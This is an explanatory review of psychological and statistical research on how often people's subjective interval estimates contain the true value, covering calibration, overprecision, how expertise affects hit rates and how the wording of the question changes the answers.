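# Human interval estimates: how often they contain the truth, and how to score them

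## What does an 80 percent interval claim, and how is the claim checked?

Someone who doesn't know the length of the Nile can still say, "I am 80 percent sure it is between 5,000 and 7,500 kilometres." This is an interval estimate, a lower and an upper bound for an unknown quantity. People often give such estimates, mostly without the percentage. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) gives the examples of an arrival time between 5:00 and 5:30, a person's age of 35 to 40, and next year's inflation at 3 to 5 percent. It also describes a leading American manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales in order to plan the capacity of a new factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not keep up with demand. Psychologists and statisticians have studied interval estimates for decades, largely because true values fall outside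 them far more often than people expect.

The 80 percent in the answer about the Nile is a subjective probability, or degree of belief. The river's length is fixed, so the percentage describes what the person knows, and someone else could reasonably give a different one. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) describes a traditional way to make such a number definite by using bets, which goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. For example, a ticket might pay one dollar if the Nile's length lies inside the interval and nothing otherwise. A person whose probability is 80 percent considers 80 cents a fair price and would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. Someone who is eager to buy at 80 cents but refuses to sell is more than 80 percent sure, so their interval is too wide to be an 80 percent interval.

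The two bounds summarize a spread of belief about the river's length. The person might think 6,000 kilometres quite likely, but 3,000 and 9,000 out of the question. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the person's probability lies. If the person sees a 10 percent chance that the river is shorter than 5,000 kilometres and a 10 percent chance that it is longer than 7,500, then 5,000 is their 10 percent quantile and 7,500 is their 90 percent quantile. The 80 percent between them is the interval's stated coverage. The interval's width is the upper bound minus the lower, here 2,500 kilometres, and a narrower interval is more informative.

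Reference works give the Nile's length as about 6,650 kilometres, so this interval contains the true value and is a hit. The hit rate of a set of intervals is the share that are hits. By the usual convention, which McKenzie and colleagues follow, a true value exactly on a bound counts as a hit. Calibration is agreement between the hit rate and the stated coverage over many intervals. In Dawid's example, a weather forecaster in Denver gives a range each day, say 63 to 67 degrees Fahrenheit, and a 75 percent probability that the maximum temperature will fall within it. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 75 percent of the ranges contain the actual maximum.

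Intervals whose hit rate falls below their stated coverage show overprecision, or excessive certainty about a quantity. Width alone doesn't determine whether intervals are overprecise. A hydrologist might give an interval only 100 kilometres wide for the length of the Nile and be perfectly calibrated over a career of such answers, while a schoolchild whose intervals are thirty times as wide could still be badly overprecise.

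### The other confidence interval

Psychologists often call these ranges "confidence intervals". McKenzie and colleagues use the term as short for "subjective confidence intervals", and they list credible intervals, uncertainty intervals, probabilistic prediction intervals and fractile assessments as other names from the literature. The short form is unfortunate because "confidence interval" already has a different meaning in classical statistics.

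*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives the classical definition of a 95 percent confidence interval as an interval from a procedure that, over repeated samples, would produce intervals containing the true value 95 percent of the time. The percentage describes the procedure. Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory in the 1930s, said it is not the probability that one particular computed interval contains the true value.

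Morey and colleagues show why the refusal matters with an old example about a lost submersible. The vessel is 10 metres long and has its rescue hatch exactly in the middle. Two bubbles rise from it independently, each from a random point along the hull, and the rescuers on the surface must infer where the hatch is. One valid 50 percent procedure takes the stretch between the two bubbles as the interval. Each bubble is equally likely to rise on either side of the hatch, so half the time they come up on opposite sides of it. But if the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, they must have come from near the two ends, and the interval is certain to contain the hatch. When they surface half a metre apart, the interval contains the hatch only about 5 percent of the time.

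A rescuer who began with equal probability for every location, and then reasoned from the bubbles on the water, would instead work out the stretch where the hatch could be and take its middle half. That half holds the hatch with probability 50 percent, whatever the gap between the bubbles. The person answering the question about the Nile makes this second kind of claim. It concerns one quantity, given what one person knows, and involves no sample or repetition.

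To check the claim, a researcher has to count how often the intervals contain the true value over many answers. Dawid points out that calibration doesn't require repeated trials under constant conditions. Intervals for the length of a river, the price of a house and tomorrow's temperature can all be counted together, as long as the person attached the same percentage to each.

### Twenty questions

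You can tell almost nothing from a single interval about whether a judge is calibrated. A calibrated judge's 80 percent intervals miss the true value about one time in five, so a miss on the Nile question is hardly evidence of a fault, and a judge whose intervals are far too narrow will still sometimes hit. A single miss can disprove only a claim of 100 percent coverage.

Suppose, then, that a judge gives 80 percent intervals for 20 quantities. If the judge is calibrated, the expected number of hits is 0.8 × 20 = 16. (McKenzie and colleagues gave their own participants the same kind of arithmetic in advance: 40 questions at 90 percent should bring about four misses.) Luck will move the count around. If the hits are independent of one another, the standard error of the hit rate, which measures its typical chance deviation, is

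√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.089,

or about 9 percentage points. A calibrated judge therefore often scores anything from 14 to 18. Twelve or fewer hits, a hit rate of 60 percent or less, would come up about 3 percent of the time, which makes such a score fair grounds for suspicion about a judge picked in advance. It is much poorer grounds for suspicion about the worst scorer in a class, because among a hundred calibrated judges about three would do that badly.

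A seriously overconfident judge can also pass this test easily. If a judge's 80 percent intervals contain the truth only 60 percent of the time, the judge will still score 13 or more on 20 questions about 42 percent of the time, and so go undetected. More questions help, but slowly. The standard error is 4 points with 100 questions and 2 points with 400.

This calculation assumes that the intervals hit or miss independently, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) gives an extreme case. An urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and one coin will be drawn and tossed ten times. Before the draw, the right probability of heads is 60 percent for every toss, but all ten tosses will land the same way. Anyone who reasons correctly about the urn is therefore sure to look miscalibrated on those ten tosses. In the paper's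 more ordinary example, Georgie is wrong about most of geography because a teacher handed out an outdated textbook. If Georgie gives intervals for the populations of 20 growing cities, they may well all be too low for that one reason, and the 20 misses would be closer to one mistake than to 20 independent ones.

A little algebra gives the size of the problem. If the hits on any two questions have correlation ρ, the standard error for n questions becomes

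√(0.8 × 0.2 / n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

If hits on 20 questions have a mild correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the hit rate rises from 9 percentage points to about 15, roughly what seven independent questions would give. Twelve hits are then only 1.3 standard errors below the expected 16. At that correlation, the standard error never drops below about 13 points, however many questions of the same sort are added. Recruiting more people has a similar limit if they all learned from the same textbook.

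Choosing unrelated topics for a quiz does not ensure that the answers are independent, because one person answers all the questions, and a habit that leads that person to set bounds too close together on the first is likely to affect the rest. Dawid discusses a typical list of such questions, which includes the height of the Eiffel Tower, the temperature at which mercury freezes, and the number of people in the USSR. Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, concluded that people who are unsure of their own calibration will never regard any two events as independent, since each answer affects how far they should trust the next.

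According to Dorst, a coherent judge, one whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, must have as their best estimate that 80 percent of their 80 percent opinions are true, whether or not they treat the questions as independent. But to become more certain that the share will be close to 80 percent as the number of questions grows, the judge must treat the questions as roughly independent. Similarly, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that judges who never learn the outcomes as they go can count on being well calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they view all the events as independent.

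The Denver forecaster, by contrast, learns yesterday's temperature before issuing today's interval. The forecaster gives each new interval a 75 percent chance of containing the temperature after taking every earlier hit and miss into account, so the hits are independent under the forecaster's own probabilities. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster of this kind must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. He treats the theorem as an embarrassment to the theory, since no realistic forecaster is that sure of their own calibration.

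A low hit rate on one short quiz may be due to bad luck or one shared piece of misinformation. The case for overprecision is stronger when hit rates fall short across different subjects and different sets of questions. Even then, Dorst would distinguish the claim that people were wrong about how often they would be right from the claim that they were irrational given their evidence. The hit rate directly tests only the first claim.

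### Which 80 percent interval?

Many different intervals can hold 80 percent of a person's probability. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants for a low and a high value such that they were 90 percent confident the truth lay between them. Such an instruction doesn't specify how much of the remaining probability should lie below the interval and how much above. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, distinguish three kinds of interval. The equal-tailed interval leaves the same probability below it as above it, so at 80 percent it runs from the 10 percent to the 90 percent quantile. The shortest interval is the narrowest one that holds at least 80 percent of the probability. The modal interval has a width fixed in advance and is placed where an interval of that width is most likely to contain the truth.

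If a person's belief is symmetric with a single peak, the equal-tailed and the shortest interval are the same. They part company for skewed quantities. Take a traveller waiting for a taxi on a quiet road, who thinks the average wait is 10 minutes and finds every longer wait less likely than every shorter one, with the probability tailing off exponentially. The traveller's intervals would be these:

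| Kind of interval | Bounds (minutes) | Width (minutes) | Probability inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed, 80 percent | 1.1 to 23.0 | 22.0 | 80 percent |
| Shortest, 80 percent | 0 to 16.1 | 16.1 | 80 percent |
| Modal, width fixed at 10 | 0 to 10 | 10 | 63 percent |

A taxi that arrives after 30 seconds falls outside the equal-tailed interval but inside the shortest one, and the opposite is true of a taxi that takes 20 minutes. Over many waits both intervals would catch 80 percent, so the hit rate alone cannot show which kind the traveller meant, even though the equal-tailed interval is more than a third wider. The modal interval would have matched the shortest if its fixed width had been 16.1 minutes. Brehmer and Gneiting prefer the equal-tailed interval, partly because its bounds are two quantiles and partly because it can be scored in a way that rewards an honest answer.

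An 80 percent interval for a count can hold more than 80 percent of the probability. Suppose a person assigns probabilities of 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent to the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3. The range from 1 to 2 holds exactly 80 percent. The ranges 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 hold 90 percent, and 0 to 3 holds 100 percent, but all three also meet the formal definition of an equal-tailed 80 percent interval. So on questions about small whole numbers, a hit rate somewhat above the stated coverage doesn't necessarily mean that people were too cautious.

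### Overprecision and the other kinds of overconfidence

Writers on the subject often say "overconfidence" where they mean overprecision. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that the word was used for three different things, which they illustrate with a ten-question quiz. A student who believes they got five answers right but got three has overestimated their performance. A student who believes their score was the best in the class, when half the class did better, shows overplacement. Overprecision is a spread of belief narrower than reality warrants. In their example, 100 students are each at least 90 percent sure that they scored below five, but 20 of them scored above five. These students are too sure of their estimates even though they think they did poorly.

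So people can be overprecise without being vain, and the other two kinds of overconfidence, overestimation and overplacement, don't rise and fall together. Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks people overestimate how well they did but believe they did worse than others, and that both errors reverse on easy tasks.

The distinction also explains why intervals are worth collecting. In most studies of overestimation, people rate their confidence in single answers, for instance on whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone who is too sure of an answer overrates both their performance and their precision, and no analysis can separate the two. Asking for a range for the length of the Nile involves no score and no comparison with anyone else, so it tests only how certain people are about the quantity.

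### Why the hit rate is not enough

McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of a house's selling price, one of $480,000 to $520,000 and one of $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $500,000, both ranges contain the price, but only the first is much use to someone deciding what to bid. They suspect that many people would still prefer the narrow estimate if the house sold for $525,000, just outside it.

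Dawid makes a similar point about rain. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated, but listeners will never learn which days are more likely to be rainy.

The trick is even simpler with intervals. A judge who answers every question about a length, a price or a population with "between zero and infinity" never misses, so the hit rate is above the stated 80 percent. The judge can bring it down to exactly 80 percent by giving an absurd range on every fifth question, such as a Nile between one and two metres long. The intervals then have the right coverage but give no useful information about the quantities. Morey and colleagues describe the same trick for the lost submersible. A procedure that gives the whole ocean half the time and a single point the other half is a valid 50 percent procedure. To tell the uninformative judge from one who knows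 some geography, a researcher has to measure the width of the intervals as well as count the hits.

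## How often do people's intervals contain the truth?

People's intervals miss the truth far more often than they should. The best-known early evidence comes from students at Harvard Business School. In *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1969) asked them for five quantiles for each of ten unknown quantities, such as the share of their fellow students who preferred bourbon to Scotch. The 25 and 75 percent quantiles bound a 50 percent interval. For some groups, the lowest and highest were the 1 and 99 percent quantiles, which bound a 98 percent interval.

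The 50 percent intervals contained the truth about a third of the time. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reports that the 98 percent intervals, which should miss 2 percent of the time, missed 46 percent of the time in one group, 39 percent in two other groups combined, and 21 percent in a group from a course for students from other departments. All these figures are from before the students had any training.

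Asking for more extreme bounds made almost no difference. Some students gave their 0.1 and 99.9 percent quantiles, and 40 percent of the true values still fell outside. Others gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible, and 47 percent fell outside, though none should have. Alpert and Raiffa also checked whether students had trouble thinking about remote possibilities. For a few students, they fitted a smooth curve through the three middle quantiles and read the extreme bounds off it. These bounds did no better, so the middle of the students' distributions was also too narrow.

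These results come from thousands of intervals but only ten questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that when many people answer only a few questions, one or two questions with surprising answers (such as the population of Outer Mongolia) can lower everyone's hit rate. A follow-up by Hession and McCarthy, which they also review, asked 37 graduate students 55 questions and got similar results. The 50 percent intervals contained the truth 25 percent of the time, and the 98 percent intervals missed it 47 percent of the time. The instructions had urged the students to check that their 50 percent interval held half of their probability. Most of those who checked made the interval narrower.

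### Questions drawn at random

Adding more questions doesn't help if the person who wrote them preferred surprising answers. One question from the literature on two-choice quizzes is "Which country has the larger population, Finland or Zambia?" A European might pick Finland, reasoning that the countries one hears about are usually bigger. That rule works for most pairs of countries but fails here, and a quiz writer looking for interesting pairs will choose ones where it fails. People who trust the rule exactly as much as they should will then look overconfident.

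The remedy is to define a population of things to ask about, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and draw from it at random. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) compared 95 sets of results from quizzes with hand-picked questions to 35 sets from quizzes with randomly drawn ones. People chose between two answers and said how sure they were, from 50 to 100 percent. Their average confidence was 73 percent on both kinds of quiz. They got 64 percent of the hand-picked questions right, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points, and 72 percent of the randomly drawn ones, an overconfidence of 1 point, which is within the margin of error.

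Critics had objected that randomly drawn questions are easier, and that people are less overconfident on easy questions. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared hand-picked and random quizzes on which people got the same share right, about 65 percent. Overconfidence was 10 points on the hand-picked questions and 5 on the random ones, so the way of choosing questions still mattered. They attributed part of the remaining 5 points to the confidence scale, which goes no lower than 50 percent, so someone who is guessing and marks it a little carelessly can only err upwards.

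Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, also used random sampling to study intervals. They found little overconfidence with two-choice questions, but people's 90 percent intervals contained the truth less than 45 percent of the time.

Random sampling corrects overconfidence on two-choice questions but not in interval estimates, because the two tasks can go wrong in different ways. On a two-choice question, a person mainly needs to know how often a rule of thumb works, and a random draw lets the rule succeed at its usual rate. For an interval, the person has to judge how far off an estimate might be. Suppose someone's guesses at city populations are typically off by 40 percent. Drawing the cities at random keeps the errors at about that size, but if the person allows only 15 percent either way, most of the intervals will still miss. People who know nothing about a subject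 can also judge their accuracy correctly on two-choice questions, since they will be right about half the time and can say so, whereas their intervals for something like a river's length can miss every time.

According to McKenzie and colleagues, people's 90 percent intervals usually contain the truth 30 to 60 percent of the time. They cite Soll and Klayman (2004) and Yaniv and Foster (1997), among others. The evidence for overprecision in intervals is much harder to dismiss than the evidence for overconfidence in two-choice quizzes.

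### Do people who know more do better?

People's intervals can miss often even when they have relevant data. Many of these studies ask undergraduates about matters such as the gestation period of the Asian elephant, but in an experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Brown gave 31 people the history of 14 quantities and asked them to forecast each one. For the American consumer price index, for example, they could see every quarterly figure for the previous eight years. Their 98 percent intervals still missed 42 percent of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, an interval from the lowest to the highest figure in the history would have contained the truth.

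McKenzie and colleagues tested the effect of knowledge by comparing experts with novices. They recruited 92 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), and 43 information technology professionals, most of them in California and many from large firms such as Hewlett-Packard and IBM. Everyone gave 90 percent intervals for the same 40 quantities, stating both bounds in answer to one question (the range format). Half the questions concerned the university, such as the distance from campus to downtown San Diego (12 miles). The other half concerned the technology industry, such as the number of personal computers shipped worldwide in 2001 (134 million). Each group was therefore expert on one half and novice on the other. The professionals were older and more of them were men. If these differences made them more cautious, their hit rate would rise on both halves, so the effect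 would cancel out when experts are compared with novices.

Half the questions in each set asked for a percentage. On these, the experts' intervals contained the truth 44 percent of the time and the novices' 41 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the experts' intervals were narrower, and their midpoints were closer to the truth.

An interval contains the true value if the distance from its midpoint to that value is at most half the interval's width. If an expert's midpoints are a third closer to the truth than a novice's, and the expert's intervals are a third narrower, then both people's intervals contain the truth on the same questions. The experts came close to this pattern on the percentage questions. Their extra knowledge made their intervals narrower but did not raise their hit rate.

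The remaining questions asked for quantities, and here experts did somewhat better: 43 percent of their intervals contained the truth, against 36 percent for novices. The experts' midpoints were again closer to the truth, but their intervals were no narrower. The gap came mostly from the students' answers about the technology industry, where they were further from the truth than the professionals and still gave narrower intervals. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the size of the numbers explains this. The true values averaged over 27 billion for the industry questions and only about 12,000 for the university ones, and a novice may find it hard to give an interval several billion wide. They expect experts and novices to normally score about the same, as they did on the percentage questions. This is a reasonable guess, since the true percentages were of similar size for both topics.

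In a second experiment, another 136 students from the university looked over the percentage questions and predicted that the experts' intervals had contained the truth 75 percent of the time and the novices' 48 percent. They were nearly right about the novices but overestimated the experts by 31 points. They also expected fellow students to do well on questions about their own university, which suggests that experts, too, overestimate how often experts' intervals contain the truth. They did correctly predict that experts' intervals would be narrower and better centred. Someone who consults an expert will probably get a narrow range near the truth, but can't count on it to contain the truth 90 percent of the time.

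### Professionals in their own field

People who make estimates for a living might do better than the technology workers, who knew their industry but were not paid to estimate its computer shipments. According to McKenzie and colleagues, Russo and Schoemaker (1992), in *Managing Overconfidence*, collected 90 and 95 percent intervals from managers and other professionals in advertising, petroleum, money management and other fields. The questions were about each person's own line of work, and the intervals typically contained the truth 40 to 60 percent of the time. There were no novices for comparison.

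The story of the manufacturer with the badly planned factory comes from the same article, and the original account differs from the later retelling. The marketing staff projected sales of 23 to 35 units a day, and the company built a highly automated plant to suit that range. A worldwide recession then pushed sales well below the bottom of that range, so the plant ran far under its breakeven point and the company lost money on unused capacity.

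In *Professional vs. amateur judgment accuracy* (2003), Önkal, Yates and colleagues had 40 professional currency forecasters and 57 well-informed amateurs predict exchange rates one day and one week ahead. The professionals' single best predictions were usually more accurate, and they tended to be better at predicting the direction of change. But their 90 percent intervals contained the actual rate no more often than the amateurs' did, and both groups' hit rates were between 40 and 56 percent. Unlike the experts in San Diego, the professionals also did not give narrower intervals. Some knowledge might even increase overconfidence about stock prices. In a study by Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991), graduate students of finance were more overconfident than undergraduates. But the students assigned probabilities to six preset ranges of price change rather than giving intervals, and the two groups'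 predictions were very similar.

Professional auditors are the main counterexample. Tomassini and colleagues (1982) asked them to estimate account balances in financial statements, and the auditors' 98 percent intervals contained the truth 93 percent of the time. Their 50 and 80 percent intervals were too wide, containing the truth more often than stated. It is hard to attribute these results to the auditors' profession, because no group of novices went through the same procedure. As McKenzie and colleagues point out, the researchers first trained the auditors in detail on probability distributions, asked for several quantiles instead of a single range, and let them revise their answers after further review and consultation.

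Some weather forecasters also did well. In two experiments by Murphy and Winkler, five forecasters gave quantiles for the next day's highest temperature, and their 75 percent intervals contained it 73 percent of the time in one experiment and 79 percent in the other. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that the forecasters missed their 75 percent intervals less often than most of the Harvard students missed their 98 percent intervals. They could not tell whether training, experience, the instructions or the quantity being forecast explained the result. The next day's temperature is a favorable case, since the forecaster has seen thousands of previous answers. In another study, by Staël von Holstein, 28 people forecast temperatures up to five days ahead and rainfall over five days. Their 98 percent intervals, worked out from the probabilities they gave to preset ranges, missed about 30 percent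 of the time.

Over more than a year, one expert on cinema audiences predicted attendance for 175 films or double bills at two local theatres and learned the result each time. Only 5 percent of the attendance figures fell outside the bounds the expert called astonishingly low and astonishingly high, but the 50 percent intervals contained just 37 percent of the figures.

Records from working life rarely contain a range with a stated probability, though they seem to offer far larger samples. *How (Over) Confident Are Financial Analysts?* (Fujiyama, 2018) summarizes research on 205,664 forecasts of American companies' 2014 earnings per share, made by 5,197 analysts. The researchers used the lowest and highest forecasts for a company within a given period as the ends of a range. Actual earnings fell inside that range about 45 percent of the time for 100-day periods and about 35 percent for 50-day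 periods. When the researchers used all the forecasts for a company, regardless of date, the figure rose to about 70 percent.

Those percentages measure something different from the laboratory ones. No analyst claimed that earnings had a 90 percent chance of falling inside the range, so there is no stated coverage to compare with the hit rate. The range also tends to widen as more forecasts go into it, which may be why longer periods score better. The figures can still serve as a baseline, as Fujiyama suggests, for checking whether one analyst's forecasts bracket the result less often than a colleague's.

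Judgments about war and diplomacy are even harder to check. A lost battle can't settle whether a general was overconfident, just as one missed interval can't settle whether the person who gave it was. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes a dispute among scholars over whether national security officials are overconfident, or underconfident because their profession discourages analysts from taking risks.

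### The results by stated coverage

Most of these studies asked for 90 or 98 percent intervals, and their hit rates do not apply to 80 percent intervals. If 45 percent of someone's 90 percent intervals contain the truth, that person falls 45 points short. Asked for 80 percent intervals, the same person might give narrower ones that contain the truth less often, or might give about the same ones and fall 35 points short.

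In a study by Selvidge (1975), students gave five quantiles for questions about their own group, such as how many of the 500 people filling in a questionnaire preferred Scotch to bourbon. Their 80 percent intervals contained the truth 76 percent of the time. The auditors' 80 percent intervals were, if anything, too wide. The students were judging people like themselves and the auditors had been trained, so neither result is strong evidence about how well people do when they give a range offhand.

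In the table, "quantiles" means that people gave several quantiles separately. The figures for Harvard students are those from before training.

| Stated coverage | Hit rate | Sample | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 33 to 36 percent | Harvard students | Quantiles |
| 50 percent | 25 percent | Graduate students, 55 questions | Quantiles |
| 50 percent | 56 percent | Students judging their own group | Quantiles |
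| 50 percent | 45 and 54 percent | Weather forecasters, two experiments | Quantiles |
| 75 percent | 73 and 79 percent | Weather forecasters, two experiments | Quantiles |
| 80 percent | 76 percent | Students judging their own group | Quantiles |
| 90 percent | Under 45 percent | People answering randomly drawn questions | Range |
| 90 percent | 44 percent (experts), 41 percent (novices) | Students and IT professionals, percentages | Range |
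| 90 percent | 43 percent (experts), 36 percent (novices) | Students and IT professionals, quantities | Range |
| 90 percent | 40 to 56 percent | Professional and amateur currency forecasters | Range |
| 90 or 95 percent | 40 to 60 percent | Managers and other professionals | Range |
| 98 percent | 54, 61 and 79 percent | Harvard students, by group | Quantiles |
| 98 percent | 58 percent | People given historical data | Quantiles |
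| 98 percent | 90 percent | Students judging their own group | Quantiles |
| 98 percent | 93 percent | Auditors, after training | Quantiles |

All the good results in the table come from people who gave quantiles, but so do some of the worst. The samples were also asked about different things, so the table can't show how much the answer format matters.

### Subject matter, sex and age

How often people's intervals contain the truth depends a good deal on the subject. Pitz (1974), in work that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, asked people for two values that split their probability into three equal parts, so the middle part should contain the truth 33 percent of the time. He chose three subjects that he expected people to know little, moderately and well. The middle part contained the truth 23 percent of the time for the populations of countries, 27 percent for the heights of well-known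 buildings and 47 percent for the ages of famous people. Alpert and Raiffa's students also did much better on the two questions about their own group than on the whole set of ten. On those two, their 50 percent intervals contained the truth 58 percent of the time, and only 17 percent of the true values lay beyond their extreme bounds.

In a business game that simulated a factory's production schedule, 32 graduate students forecast events up to three "days" ahead. Their 98 percent intervals missed the true value 7 percent of the time at one day, 24 percent at two days and 32 percent at three days.

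Pitz found that hit rates rise with knowledge, while McKenzie and colleagues found that experts in San Diego did hardly better than novices. These results can differ because McKenzie and colleagues held the questions fixed and changed the people, whereas Pitz changed the questions. Topics differ in more than how well people know them. For instance, a guess at a famous person's age can't be far off in either direction, while a guess at a country's population can be off by a factor of ten. Lichtenstein and colleagues found only scattered evidence that difficulty and calibration are linked for intervals.

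Klayman and colleagues found that overconfidence varied with the subject of the questions and from person to person, and that men's intervals were more overprecise than women's. That difference doesn't predict how a particular man or woman will do. In the San Diego study, 65 percent of the technology professionals were men, compared with 24 percent of the students, but the professionals had the higher hit rate on the percentage questions. The two groups also differed in age, education and work, so this result doesn't refute the sex difference, but it suggests that other differences between people can easily outweigh it.

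Prims and Moore, in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, point out that systematic studies have given little support to the popular belief that the young are overconfident and the old are careful. Young people, especially young men, do seem to make riskier choices, but a person can take a large risk while judging the odds correctly. The technology professionals averaged 37 years of age and the students about 20. Across the percentage questions, the two groups' 90 percent intervals together contained the truth 41 percent of the time.

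## How much does the way of asking change the result?

People often give different numbers when asked for an 80 percent interval than when asked for the 10 and 90 percent quantiles, even though the bounds of an equal-tailed 80 percent interval are those quantiles. The table lists the main formats, with example wording for a question about the length of the Nile.

| Format | Wording |
|---|---|
| Range | "I am 80 percent sure it is between __ and __ kilometres." |
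| Two-point | "I am 90 percent sure it is longer than __." Then, as a separate question: "I am 90 percent sure it is shorter than __." |
| Three-point | The two-point questions, plus: "It is just as likely to be longer than __ as shorter." |
| Binned | "How likely is it to be under 2,000 kilometres? From 2,000 to 3,999? From 4,000 to 5,999?" and so on up to "10,000 or more". The answers must add up to 100 percent. |
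| Histogram | The same question as in the binned format, but the person drags a slider for each bin, and the bars form a picture of the distribution. |
| Four-step | "Realistically, what is the lowest it could be? What is the highest? What is your best guess? How confident are you, in percent, that it lies between your lowest and highest values?" |

The third blank in the three-point format is the median, or 50 percent quantile. People can also answer the same question by marking their bounds on a scale instead of typing them.

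### One question or two

Soll and Klayman (2004) compared the first three formats in three experiments, using 80 percent intervals. In the first experiment, with 32 participants, intervals from the range format contained the truth 39 percent of the time, and intervals from the two-point format 57 percent. So asking for the bounds separately removed nearly half of the shortfall from 80 percent.

In the second experiment, another 30 people used the three-point format and their hit rate was 66 percent, a further gain of 9 points, though this compares two different groups of people. The third experiment tested the two formats directly with 42 participants and found hit rates of 51 percent for two-point and 59 percent for three-point, with the gain appearing in only one subject area. The evidence for adding a median is therefore much weaker than the evidence for separating the bounds. It also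 made no difference whether people gave the median before, between or after the bounds, according to Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), who review this work in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*.

Soll and Klayman's explanation is that people search their knowledge twice when they set the bounds separately. Someone looking for a low value for the Nile's length thinks of reasons it might be short, then starts again for the high value. In *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked one group for both bounds in a single question, a second group for only the lower bound and a third for only the upper. The second group's lower bounds and the third group's upper bounds together made a wider interval than the first group gave.

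The difference in stated percentages probably explains little of the gain. People in the two-point format read "90 percent" where people in the range format read "80 percent", and the higher number might have made them more careful. But people barely adjust their intervals to the stated percentage, as described later in this section.

Asking for the two ends of an interval separately doesn't always raise the hit rate. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 residents of Pittsburgh to forecast the city's highest temperature one month ahead. Each person gave a 90 percent interval as a range and also, in separate questions, the 5 and 95 percent quantiles. The intervals formed from the quantiles were almost 10 degrees Fahrenheit wider on average, but both formats had a hit rate of 74 percent. Since everyone answered in both formats, in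 an order that the researchers didn't record, one answer may have influenced the other. Eight people also gave very extreme quantiles, which raised the average width without making anyone else's interval more likely to contain the true temperature.

### A probability for every bin

Haran and colleagues were mainly interested in the binned format, which they call SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). They thought that people leave out extreme values because they don't think of them, and that seeing every possible value listed would help.

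The Pittsburgh forecast had nine bins: below 40 degrees, seven bins of ten degrees each, and 110 or above. Participants could not continue until their probabilities added up to 100 percent. To work out a 90 percent interval from each person's answers, the researchers started with the most probable bin and added its neighbours until they reached 90 percent, using only part of a bin when the whole bin would have taken the total past 90.

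Suppose someone gives 15 percent to the 50s, 45 percent to the 60s, 30 percent to the 70s and 10 percent to the 80s. By this rule, their 90 percent interval runs from 50 to 80 degrees, and the remaining 10 percent lies above it. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, an equal-tailed interval from the same answers would run from about 53 to 85. The rule tends to produce short intervals, so it doesn't make the binned format look better than it is.

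The table shows the hit rates for 90 percent intervals in the three experiments, with the average width in brackets where the comparison is simple.

| Quantity | Range | Two-point | Binned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh (103 people) | 74 percent (24 degrees) | 74 percent (33 degrees) | 88 percent (32 degrees) |
| Temperature in Washington (116 people) | 29 percent | Not used | 74 percent |
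| Election years of presidents (334 people) | 54 percent (18 years) | Not used | 77 percent (36 years) |

The binned format did best every time, but the two temperature experiments are weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of participants, because everyone in an experiment was forecasting nearly the same thing. The actual temperatures were between 67 and 73 degrees in Pittsburgh and between 31 and 40 in Washington, so people's intervals tended to contain or miss the truth together. This may be one reason the range format scored 74 percent in one city and 29 percent in the other, where only 24 people used it.

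The true temperatures also fell near the middle of the range the bins covered. In the Washington experiment, some people saw bins covering −15 to 84 degrees and others saw −65 to 134. Both lists were centered at about 35 degrees, so anyone who took the middle of the list as a hint would have done well.

The third experiment avoids both problems. People estimated when 16 American presidents were first elected, and the answers were spread across the twentieth century. In both formats, people could only give years from 1900 to 1999, so the bins gave no extra information about the answers. The binned format still raised the hit rate by 23 points, but it was still 13 points below the stated 90 percent. The binned intervals were twice as wide, but their midpoints were no closer to the truth.

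Some of the extra width comes from the size of the bins. With bins of a decade, a person who knows that Kennedy was elected in 1960 can only put 100 percent on the 1960s, and their interval then covers most of the decade. In Washington, people who saw about twice as many bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for people who saw fewer. That increase was too small to offset the smaller bin size, so their intervals were narrower. A researcher can therefore make people look more or less certain by changing the bins.

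Haran and colleagues also found that people gave wider intervals in the range format if they had used the binned format first. Half of the participants in the presidents experiment used the bins for the first eight presidents and the range format for the other eight. Their range-format intervals averaged 20.8 years, against 15.6 years for people who started with the range format. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found no such carry-over with an earlier method. They almost eliminated overconfidence by having people judge the probability that a given interval contained the true value, but people who went back to producing their own intervals made them too narrow again.

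### Wider intervals from more confident people

In ten preregistered studies reported in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) usually found that filling in the bins made people more sure of their best guess. They had expected it to make people less sure, as it should if it makes them consider that they might be wrong.

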